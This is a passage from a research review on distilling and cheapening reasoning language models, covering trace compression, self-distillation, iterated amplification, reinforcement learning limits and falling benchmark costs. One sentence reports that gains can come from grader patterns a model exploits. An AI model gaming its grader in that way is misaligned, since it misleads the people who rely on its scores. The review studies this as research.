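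A simpler approach is to shorten the traces before training the student on them. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers. They had two other models shorten the traces to 9 to 21% of their original length while keeping the essential steps, then trained students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on the full or the shortened versions.

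Shortening the traces cut the training text to 12–30% of its original size and made the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student with both teachers. A nine-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% after training on full traces from the larger teacher, and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on shortened ones, depending on which model rewrote them. If reasoning becomes five times shorter and accuracy falls by three points, a correct answer still costs about a fifth as much. Shortening the other teacher's traces lowered a 20-billion-parameter student's accuracy by seven or eight points. The tests were mostly grade-school arithmetic, common sense and multiple-choice science and medicine, so the loss on competition problems could be larger.

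For some students, the wording of the shortened traces mattered as well as their length. Griot and colleagues cut off full traces at the length of the shortest rewritten ones. The smallest student and the Llama student usually learned less from these fragments than from the rewritten traces, although the larger students did about as well with either. Training on final answers alone was cheapest but gave the worst results. The nine-billion-parameter student reached 78.1% at best, and in a second run almost all its responses ran to the length limit. One of the smallest students had a milder form of this problem even with rewritten traces. It failed to stop on 23% of questions, and a few such responses can cancel the saving from many short ones.

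Masked self-distillation is meant to move a chosen share of a model's reasoning into its parameters. Kalwar and colleagues start with two copies of one model. The teacher copy receives a problem and the first part of a correct reasoning trace, while the student copy receives only the problem. Training then proceeds as in ordinary on-policy distillation. Because the teacher's probabilities are conditioned on the early reasoning, the student learns to continue as if it had done that reasoning. The larger the share that only the teacher sees, the less the student should need to write.

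It was possible to hide the whole trace for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model scored 86% when it answered directly, in about 260 tokens, and 94% when it thought first, in about 2,300. After training, it scored about 92% with an eighth of the tokens that thinking had needed, only slightly more than direct answering had used.

Graph coloring, in which a model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, gave a different result. With thinking, a model solved 92% of the puzzles using about 6,000 tokens each. Hiding between 30% and 70% of the reasoning trace produced a student that beat its teacher by four or five points and wrote about a third to a half less. Hiding all of it produced a student that wrote only about 70 tokens and solved 12%, a smaller share than before training. One likely reason is that the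 model needs the computation it performs while writing out its reasoning, and writing 70 tokens involves little more than a hundredth of the arithmetic of writing 6,000.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the bare solutions scored 88.7% on the same puzzles, using 68 tokens per answer. But it scored only 11.4% on harder networks that needed six colors, and zero on grade-school mathematics, where it wrote until it reached the limit. It had apparently learned a shortcut for one kind of puzzle and lost other abilities.

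The partly masked students performed much better on problems outside their training. On the six-color puzzles, the best of them scored 80%, compared with 45% for the teacher, and used about half the tokens. A student given the same training puzzles with nothing hidden scored only 47%, so practice on the subject does not explain the improvement. Training on grade-school math problems carried over fully to MATH-500 but only partly to AIME 2025. The version with 30% of the trace hidden came close to its teacher's accuracy on AIME 2025 and saved less than a quarter of the tokens, while versions with more hidden lost accuracy.

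Even less of the savings remained when eight-billion-parameter models trained on grade-school mathematics were tested on graph coloring. The most accurate of them used only about a fifth fewer tokens than its teacher and solved 87% of the puzzles, compared with the teacher's 95.5%. Models trained on graph coloring kept most of their savings when tested on mathematics.

Kalwar and colleagues also combined the two kinds of saving by distilling an eight-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On graph coloring, the partly masked students scored 30 to 40 points higher than the same small model thinking at full length, and they wrote far fewer tokens. Graph coloring suits this method because a program can generate and check as many training puzzles as the developer wants.

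## Repeating the cycle of extra thinking and retraining

The fourth premise of the affordability argument is that developers can amplify a model with extra thinking or search, train the next model on the results, and repeat the process to make the best available models more capable. This loop, known as iterated distillation and amplification, took a Go program from playing random moves to playing far better than the best humans. For language models, published results show gains from one round or a few, mostly in mathematics and programming, but not yet the sustained improvement seen in Go.

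### How the loop worked in Go

Three groups published versions of the idea in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber called theirs expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described another in *Benign model-free RL*, and DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero around a third. Ord's essay for Forethought explains AlphaGo Zero's training step by step:

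1. A neural network looks at a board position. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance that the player to move will win.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times to suggest moves and judge positions. The search finds better moves than the network would on its own, at a much higher cost. This is the amplification.
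3. Training shifts the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices, and its estimates of who will win toward the actual results. This is the distillation.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, so the search improves too, and the network has something better to learn from.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network stopped getting meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose. The final program, using search, had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. The same network without search was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

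Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players:

weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

The difference is 2,130 points, so the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the same network with search. Nobody can measure such a gap directly, so the ratings depend on chains of games between closer opponents. Training had produced a network that could play at a professional level while evaluating each position only once. But most of the advantage over human players still came from search, which had to run again at every move.

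The loop therefore improved the best attainable play and also made strong play possible with little computation, but play with little computation remained far weaker than the best. If language models behave the same way, repeated distillation could produce very capable systems that are still expensive to run at their best.

### Long reasoning as the amplifier

For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model such as GPT-4o, amplifying it with long hidden reasoning, and training the next model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. Developers more often train the next model on the reasoning as well. The new model still thinks at length but more effectively, which can make it more capable without making its answers cheaper.

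*STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this cycle. A model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer. Where the model fails, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They fine-tune the original model on both kinds of reasoning, then use the improved model to produce the next set. Seeing the answer lets the model learn from questions it could not solve alone, but it may also teach the model to justify an answer instead of finding one.

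DeepSeek's R1 went through about one and a half rounds of the cycle. DeepSeek retrained the base model on an intermediate version's filtered outputs and other data, and the result scored about four points higher on AIME 2024 than the intermediate version. But even after a second round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. That difference is less than one problem on a thirty-problem contest. DeepSeek also wanted readable reasoning traces and broader skills, which AIME does not measure.

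Developers also carry outputs from one model generation to the next, as the Qwen team did with QwQ-32B's responses. In a 2026 example, the coding company Cursor trained its model Composer 2.5 by placing a short hint in the context of a teacher copy of the model, then training the model to behave as if it had seen the hint. These cases show that model outputs become later training data, but it is hard to tell from them how much ability each generation gets from the previous one, because a new generation usually also has a better base model and more reinforcement learning.

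### Finding something to learn from

The rules of Go determine the winner, so AlphaGo Zero always had reliable feedback. A language model has comparable feedback only where a program can check its work. On other tasks, the score often comes from another model, or from the same one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that as the score becomes less independent of the model being trained, the measured gains depend more on the base model, the choice of tasks and patterns in the grader that the model can exploit. The survey also reports that reasoning learned from checkable problems helps much less with general question answering.

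Even a perfect checker doesn't help if every attempt fails. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually compares each attempt's score with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if all the scores are zero, the average is zero too, and the problem contributes nothing to training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one success only 15% of the time. A group of 256 contains one 92% of the time, but takes 16 times as much compute. The problems just beyond a model's ability, which are the most important for its training, are therefore also the ones that take the most compute to use.

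Tree search might find successes more efficiently, but DeepSeek tried it for R1 and gave up. The company had the model break its answers into parts and search over them, guided by a second model that scored unfinished answers. Because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game has moves, DeepSeek had to limit the search, which tended to trap it among mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also could not train the second model to score partial answers well enough. Search improved results at run time, but repeated rounds of search and retraining did not keep improving the model.

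Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) suggests that this failure was specific to one design. It used tree search in four rounds of self-training with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. However, a much larger model supplied the data for the first round, so the process did not start from the small model's own ability. Most developers have since relied on the simpler method of letting a model write long attempts and keeping or rewarding the good ones.

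### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The loop could also stall because training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

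Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model was reasonably likely to produce the trained model's solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent without introducing new ones. They also concluded that distillation from a stronger teacher did widen the range of problems a model could solve, though this leaves open where the stronger teacher would come from.

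Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches, and the model may then lose solutions to other problems.

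In their main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model went through its training problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the decline in the 256-attempt score came from these later passes, which barely improved single-attempt accuracy. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

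They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems it hadn't solved before but failed on a larger number that it had. Luck accounts for part of both the gains and the losses. A model with a one-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next batch without having learned anything. The experiment with selected training problems is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

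Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained a small network to recognise images, showing it some classes much more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on the rare classes at first widened the range of images the network could classify within several attempts. With longer training, the range shrank again because the network was forgetting the common classes. A network that started from random parameters did not lose range this way.

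Language models showed a similar pattern. Training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones, while training on hard problems did the most to extend the range of problems a model could solve but eventually caused forgetting. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has little to forget, so new abilities show up in the overall score. In mathematics, where the base model has already learned a great deal, losses on easier problems can hide these gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

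Looking inside the models has not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and significant by the end. The two results concern different parts of the models' behavior, so both could be right. Thirteen is also a small number, and the second paper describes a larger core that already existed in the base model.

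Whether a solution was already possible in principle matters less for the loop than how likely the model is to produce it. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could in principle have played any winning game. Training made good moves common enough for the next round of search to build on them. A language model could improve the same way if making one-in-a-thousand solutions common also made one-in-a-million solutions to harder problems about a thousand times more likely. The experiments with 256 attempts cannot detect such a change unless it is very large, and few of them follow a model through several rounds.

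Cai and colleagues ran three rounds. In each, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models of seven or eight billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A few dozen well-chosen solutions were evidently enough to restart learning on problems where it had stalled. But a teacher had to supply them, so the method can more easily help a weaker model catch up than help the strongest model advance.

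### A model as its own teacher

The strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. On-policy self-distillation instead uses a copy of the student as the teacher and shows that copy the correct solution, in the hope that the student will learn to reason as if it had known the solution too.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied this to five reasoning models. All five got worse. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem:

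| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

Giving the teacher the solutions seems to have caused the harm. The smallest model's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when an eight-billion-parameter teacher scored its attempts without seeing the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see them. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

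A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". In one attempt that was heading for a wrong answer, the informed teacher penalised the student for writing "But wait", where reconsidering might have helped. After training with an informed teacher, the smallest model used "wait" about a third less often per thousand tokens. The researchers do not claim to have proved that this caused the loss of accuracy.

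The damage also depended on how long the models could think. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the retrained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did as well or worse. Self-teaching had made short reasoning more effective but removed some of the benefit of long reasoning. This may suit a developer who wants cheap answers, but it makes the cycle harder to repeat, because the next round needs a model that benefits from extra thinking.

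Training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, which may have contributed to the loss, although the uninformed teacher produced a gain under the same limit. Kalwar and colleagues' masked self-distillation, which shows the teacher only the first part of a correct trace, avoided this loss on graph-coloring puzzles. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the informed teacher's internal activity to encourage reconsideration and to discourage mention of the solution, since students had begun to cite a reference solution they could not see. This improved accuracy on AIME and HMMT over ordinary self-distillation and returned the rate of reconsideration to its original level. The fault in self-teaching with solutions may therefore be fixable, but the method also requires solutions that someone has already found.

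### Gains from a weaker teacher

Another way to improve a model without a stronger teacher is to run reinforcement learning on a smaller model, where each attempt takes less compute, and transfer what it learned to the larger one. Having the larger model imitate the smaller one directly fails when the larger model is already better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 after imitating a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3%.

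They then transferred only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model. The student writes an attempt, and two versions of the small model, from before and after reinforcement learning, give a probability to each token. The score is the difference:

score for a token = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small teacher model's probability of "wait" from 0.1 to 0.3, and the larger student already gives it 0.5. Imitation would give "wait" a score of log 0.3 − log 0.5, or −0.51, and lower the student's probability toward 0.3. The new method gives it a score of log 0.3 − log 0.1, or +1.10, and raises the student's probability above 0.5, because raising it helped the teacher.

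There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, then for any complete answer:

log(probability after) − log(probability before) = reward / β − constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given problem, so comparing the two versions recovers the reward, up to scale, without checking the student's answers. Real training only approximates this, and the recovered reward may not be accurate for text that the small model would never write.

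| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

All three students improved on both contests, including two that had started above the teacher. Each gain is only one to three problems out of thirty, but a second pair of small models from a different training process also produced gains. The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about 32 GPU hours, not including training the small teacher. Another group needed more than 5,000 GPU hours to reach a comparable score by direct reinforcement learning on that model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a closely related method that adds the difference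 between a stronger and a weaker model to the student's base model and uses the result as the teacher.

These results weaken the objection that distillation can only copy ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, since a student can end up outperforming every model that taught it. Developers may also be able to do some of the costly trial and error on small models. But the largest models tested had only four to seven billion parameters, and the experiments covered only contest mathematics. A small model also has to solve some of the problems before it can learn anything from reinforcement learning, so this method may help little with problems that only the largest models can attempt.

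### Longer thinking or better thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord doubts that recent progress owes much to lasting improvements of this kind. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and measured how far the base model fell below that line. This gap is the improvement from training at the same answer length. The rest came from writing more, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

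| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier put the split at about half and half, by counting everything the reasoning model could do with its thinking switched off as a gain from training. Ord points out that even in that mode the model wrote about twice as much as the base model. His split is better for working out costs, since the user must pay for those tokens, but it understates how much training contributed to the gains. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning well, and a base model would not get the same 28 points just by writing 30 times as much.

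In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord argues that more reinforcement learning is also a poor substitute for more thinking. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, but soon they will not be able to. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to require more reasoning tokens and higher running costs.

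Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and that methods have probably improved since the charts were made. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. If the same held for the largest models, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute would match 100 times the inference compute, and the 10,000-fold figure would no longer apply.

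A different objection is that Ord's comparison covers only one generation of models. Long reasoning is expensive when a user pays for it on every question, but a developer can also use it to make training data. When a model finds a solution after many dead ends, the next model can learn from the correct trace to take the direct route. Ord's essay for Forethought described this possibility months earlier, so the disagreement is about how much this is happening.

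Comparing successive models at a fixed number of output tokens would help settle this. If newer models score higher at the same length, the models themselves now have some ability that used to require longer thinking. If they score higher only by writing more, the gains permanently raise the cost of running the model. Ord calls the comparison between generations of reasoning models the more important piece of further work, but notes that outsiders cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the other changes between public models.

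The available comparisons suggest that the improvement lasts. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported a larger change on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, almost nine times as many as the roughly five million GPT-5.2 needed in December.

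The cost of that FrontierMath score fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was roughly three times as expensive. The higher price may reflect a larger model, in which case GPT-5.2 replaced some of the written reasoning with extra computation per token. Epoch AI also reports that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. It says that reinforcement learning does not seem to be driving this improvement, which may depend on larger models.

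The fixed-token evidence therefore counts against the idea that all recent progress comes from longer thinking, but it does not show that training on earlier models' reasoning caused the improvement. A cleaner test would train the same base model with and without those reasoning traces and compare the two at equal length. DeepSeek's experiment with V2.5 came close to this. Reasoning data improved the model's programming score with little change in answer length, so the model benefited from another model's long thinking without thinking much longer itself. At least some of the gain in mathematics may have come from the extra text, because the answers there became much longer.

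## How fast costly abilities have become cheap, and who can copy them

Between 2021 and early 2025, when a language model set a record on a standard benchmark, a model that scored at least as well usually sold for a tenth of the price within a year. More recent data, which include reasoning models, suggest that the cost of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. That is fast enough to support the fifth premise of the affordability argument, except in forecasts that look only a few years ahead. It is much less clear how much of the fall comes from distillation, because better chips, better software and competition also lower prices.

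### What o3's ARC-AGI score cost

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o solved only 5% of them. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 private puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

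Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher score came from more attempts, not longer ones. At the token price ARC Prize has used since December 2025, six attempts cost about $27 per puzzle and 1,024 attempts cost $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The extra attempts solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles and cost an additional $453,000, which is about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

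All these prices are estimates. The o3 preview had no list price because OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so ARC Prize used prices from related models. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports the original figure of $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles, or $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, and the news site Data Phoenix put the cheaper setting at around $200 per puzzle. The current figures use the price of o3-pro.

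| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Six attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The estimate rose tenfold and then fell by almost as much, even though the test was already over. The price drop is more than seven times as large when measured from the March estimate as when measured from the current one.

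ARC Prize expected this kind of ability to compete with human work fairly soon. Its account doesn't include a price for a later general-purpose model with the same score, so any estimate of the wait has to rely on wider price trends. If costs fell five- to tenfold a year, the 75.7% result would match the price of human work after nine to twelve months, and the 87.5% result after three to four years. How soon an ability becomes affordable can therefore depend heavily on the score the buyer needs.

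Much cheaper programs could already do well on the puzzles in 2024. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of low-compute entries from its contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, scored 81% on another private set. But those entrants built their programs for ARC puzzles, whereas o3 could also write software and answer science questions. So a cheap system that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may not be able to replace it on other tasks.

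### How long buyers have waited

In early 2025, Epoch AI compiled the best evidence on how long costly abilities take to become cheap. It took the scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. Prices are per million tokens, averaged over input and output tokens.

The published data cover 21 such milestones. For each one, the wait can be measured as the time until a model with at least the same score cost no more than a tenth as much. The waits range from two to 16 months, with a median of ten. These are some of them:

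| Benchmark | Model to match | Price | First match at a tenth of the price or less | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | $2.19 | 14 months |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | $0.50 | 12 months |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 7 months |
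| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | $6.00 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | $0.48 | 6 months |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.26 | 2 months |

The true waits are probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI left out milestones with fewer than four price points, so an ability that stayed expensive would not appear. The 21 waits are also not independent, since five of them end with GPT-4o mini. A cheap model may match a benchmark score partly because its developer trained it on similar questions, a practice Epoch AI thinks became more common after the start of 2024.

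Epoch AI also fitted an exponential trend to the price of reaching each milestone. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, or 200-fold using only data from 2024 onward. The fastest rates come from short periods, so they are a poor basis for extrapolation. For example, GPT-4o mini came out two months after GPT-4o at a twenty-ninth of the price, a pace that would have cut the price a hundred-million-fold if it had continued for a year.

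DeepSeek's R1 students allow a rough estimate of the lag for models that run on a home computer. The seven-billion-parameter student needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, eight months after GPT-4o. The student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics and nearly matched it on GPQA Diamond.

Eight months makes the lag look short, because GPT-4o did not use long reasoning. R1 did, and when R1 and the student were released, the student scored more than 20 points lower on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. The lag is also likely to be longer for work with tools, where small students have done much worse than their teachers.

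### The cost of a whole answer

Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they write so many more tokens that a price per token says little about what an answer costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing a whole benchmark run. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged, with prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and fitted this equation:

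log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here logit(score) is log[score / (1 − score)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The key number, c, is the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. With natural logarithms, a c of −1.95 would mean that the cost falls by a factor of seven each year. In the main version, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, reasoning that a careful buyer would not choose it.

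The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond and on a set of practice AIME problems fell about five- to tenfold a year. This is much slower than the median rate of decline Epoch AI found. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues point to the extra tokens that reasoning models write and to their own data, which cover a later period and more models. The cost of a FrontierMath score fell at a similar rate, threefold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, or about fivefold a year.

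The evidence is weak for the work that matters most to forecasts of human-level AI. The average fall in price on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, was similar. But that estimate is based on only 21 prices from 19 models, and it is too uncertain to rule out no fall at all.

The rate also varied with the level of ability. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. One possible reason is that the price of an ability drops quickly when the ability is new and then levels off. If so, assuming a constant rate underestimates how long the last part of the fall will take. The price of o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI would need to fall 900-fold to reach the human price, and the first hundredfold drop might take much less time than the remaining ninefold.

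List prices have fallen more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (1.6-fold). These are prices for a class of model, and the models in each class kept improving, so buyers also got better models for their money.

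The best available performance has not become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. The savings therefore go only to buyers who need a fixed level of ability and can wait until it sells for a small fraction of its original price.

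### How much of the fall is due to distillation

None of these estimates separates the effect of distillation from other causes of falling prices. Epoch AI names smaller models and better hardware as well-known reasons and adds that lower profit margins may also have contributed, but it modeled none of these. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation only as a possible reason why the price of strong performance falls fastest. They give another possible reason, which is designs like DeepSeek's that use a fraction of their parameters for each token.

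To narrow the range, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, because competition between hosts should keep the prices of those models close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the falling price of chips. That left a fall of about threefold per year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. Chips and competition would then account for the other 1.7- to 3.3-fold. The threefold fall still combines distillation with better architectures, better training data and more efficient serving software, so it is closer to an upper bound on the direct effect of distillation than an estimate of it.

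Some price cuts cannot be due to distillation, because the model stayed the same. In Epoch AI's data, the price of GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens in less than ten months, and the price of Meta's Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 in four and a half months. Only cheaper chips, better serving software or lower profit margins can explain a lower price for the same weights.

In other cases, prices fell too fast for better chips to be the main cause. GPT-4o mini came out two months after GPT-4o at about 1/29 of the price, and hardware does not improve that much in two months. Most of the difference must come from the model itself or from OpenAI's pricing, but the price data do not show how OpenAI made the smaller model, so they are not evidence for distillation.

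When a developer does describe its model as distilled, the saving varies widely. By the estimates in the earlier section on costs, solving an AIME problem costs about 75% less with DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student than with R1, but only about 5% less with the 32-billion-parameter student. R1's architecture saves more than either distillation, since a dense model of the same size would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token. That comparison somewhat overstates the architecture's benefit, because the dense model would probably be more capable.

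The smaller student's saving is also a one-time gain, equal to slightly more than one year of progress at the threefold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues found. For distillation to sustain that rate, developers would have to keep producing smaller students that match the previous year's teachers, and part of the improvement would probably have to come from better base models.

Even a developer may find it hard to tell how much a particular teacher model contributed. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes training processes with many stages. A developer might use a GPT model to create a first batch of examples, train a small model on them to convert documents into clean text, and then use the small model to prepare large amounts of training data for another model. GPT contributed something to the final model, but much of what that model learned came from the documents.

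Distillation can also lower prices indirectly. If a rival sells a distilled model with similar abilities, the original developer may have to cut its price without changing its model. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among mid-scoring proprietary models but not among open ones, and they suspect competition caused it. Researchers who count such a drop as a change in margins would miss any contribution from distilled rivals.

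### Who can copy an expensive model

A company can distil its own models freely, since it has their complete reasoning traces and token probabilities. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that it released openly (CNAS, 2026). Outsiders have fewer options because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and OpenAI hides its models' exact reasoning.

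Hiding the reasoning seems to make copying less effective. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI study from November in which student models fine-tuned on exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those fine-tuned on summaries. The advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning when the models had larger inference budgets. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but the result agrees with Griot and colleagues' finding that full traces produced better students than shortened ones. Their students still learned a good deal from the shortened traces, so showing only summaries may slow copying without stopping it.

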